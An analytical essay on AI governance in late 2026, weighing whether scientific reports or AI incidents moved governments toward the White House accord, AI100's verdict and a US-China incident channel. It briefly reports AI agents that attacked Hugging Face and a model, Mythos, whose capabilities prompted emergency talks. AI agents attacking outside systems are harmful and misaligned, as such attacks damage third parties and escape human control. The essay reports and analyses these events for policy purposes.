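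On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, like the measures governments had favoured in New Delhi.

The idea of an external auditor may have come from the first Report, which found that outside evaluators lacked time and access, but the companies had more immediate sources. California's experts and the EU's Code of Practice had also called for outside scrutiny, and 17 days earlier Amodei had proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Checking that a company follows its own procedures is also different from testing whether a model can hack a bank.

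More than 20 countries also signed an open letter on human control of AI. The subject alone doesn't connect the letter to the Report. Governments warned of unintended problems of control in the Bletchley Declaration, before Bengio's team had written any of the Report, and Chinese leaders have used the phrase "human control" for years. A citation or a drafter's account would be better evidence of a connection between the Report and either the letter or the accord.

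Some politicians cited warnings from within the AI industry. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay in which he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, shared the essay, asked how many more warnings from leading scientists and engineers lawmakers would need before they acted, and called for a pause in advanced AI development (VOA).

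### Stanford's AI100 verdict

AI100 is a Stanford University study in which a panel of researchers assesses the effects of AI every five years. Its third report, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, came out on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI summed up the report's subject as a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance".

The panel was harsh about international talks. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, relaying Japan's Yomiuri, reported its conclusion that the negotiations since Bletchley had brought no progress. Summits, treaties and declarations had appeared piecemeal, and the declarations had neither legal force nor any effect on norms. The panel also found that attention had moved from safety to economic benefits, and blamed the United States and China for treating AI as a contest they must win. It thought that rules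 would be possible only if the two cooperated, and was pessimistic that the leading countries would keep to them. (Kommersant's headline refers to a five-year cycle of talks, but five years is the interval between the reports. The talks began in 2023.)

The panel's account of the summits matches the record from Paris and New Delhi. Its judgement of "no progress" is more debatable, because the panel measures progress by legal force. That measure misses what the network of AI institutes has learned from its joint tests about getting comparable results. The US–China channel would also fail the panel's standard, since it rests on a fact sheet and a promise to keep talking, but it brings together the two countries whose cooperation the panel considered necessary.

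Fragmentation also meant that the United States could leave the Report's advisory panel and still stay in the network and open a channel to Beijing. This advantage is missing from the verdict, at least as newspapers reported it.

AI100 also treated the agent incidents as a turning point. The panel said that risks that sounded like science fiction five years earlier were now real. It admitted that its 2021 report had not foreseen ChatGPT, and warned that the new one would be out of date by the time people read it. It also found that armed forces in active conflicts had already used lethal weapons without human involvement in the decision to strike. If so, the practice had already begun when Bessent announced, ten days later, the understanding meant to prevent it.

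### Did events or documents move governments?

The sequence of events suggests that governments reacted to what AI systems did rather than to what scientists wrote. Between January 2025 and February 2026, Bengio's team published two full editions of the Report and two updates, with a Chinese nominee on the advisory panel throughout, but Washington and Beijing held no official talks on AI in that period. Within weeks of Mythos they were discussing an emergency channel, and officials named the model as the reason. The vocabulary also came from elsewhere, as neither "super intelligence" nor "incident" is distinctive of the Report. A senior American official compared the channel to those the two countries already have in other sensitive areas.

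The comparison is a little unfair to the scientists, because the long silence was partly due to American politics. According to Sullivan, the Trump team was not interested in talks in early 2025, regardless of what the Report said. The Report was also of little use to an official who wanted to justify an incident channel in September, because it had stated seven months earlier that no such attack had been reported. The UN panel published a report on agents in September, but addressed it to the General Assembly.

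Experts still helped governments learn about the events. Anthropic's own tests showed what Mythos could do, and METR investigated how the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved. Each of their reports covered a particular model or incident and came out within weeks. These reports seem to have reached ministers faster than a careful survey of the whole field could have.

The other view is that the scientific documents had prepared officials to understand the incidents. In 2024 the Chinese delegates had called runaway AI academic, and by November 2026 President Xi was talking to Trump about keeping AI under human control. In those two years Chinese scientists signed statements on this danger and advised on the Report. Some of them have access to senior officials, so some of this work very likely reached Xi's advisers. But Premier Li Qiang had talked about human control in 2025, and the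 incidents alone could have persuaded the Chinese government that the risk was practical. Only interviews with the officials involved could show how much the scientists contributed.

The first view better explains when governments acted. The second may explain why they recognised the incidents as a problem of control and not just failures of computer security, though the public record doesn't prove it.

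The scientists could have more influence on the next step, defining which incidents the channel covers. Triolo expected this to need technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions. The American staff could come from CAISI, which helped to agree the network's common testing methods, and the Chinese staff from the China AI Safety and Development Association, several of whose leaders have taken part in IDAIS. If the two governments give the work to these bodies, some of the people behind the scientific documents will help write the rules for when one government must warn the other.
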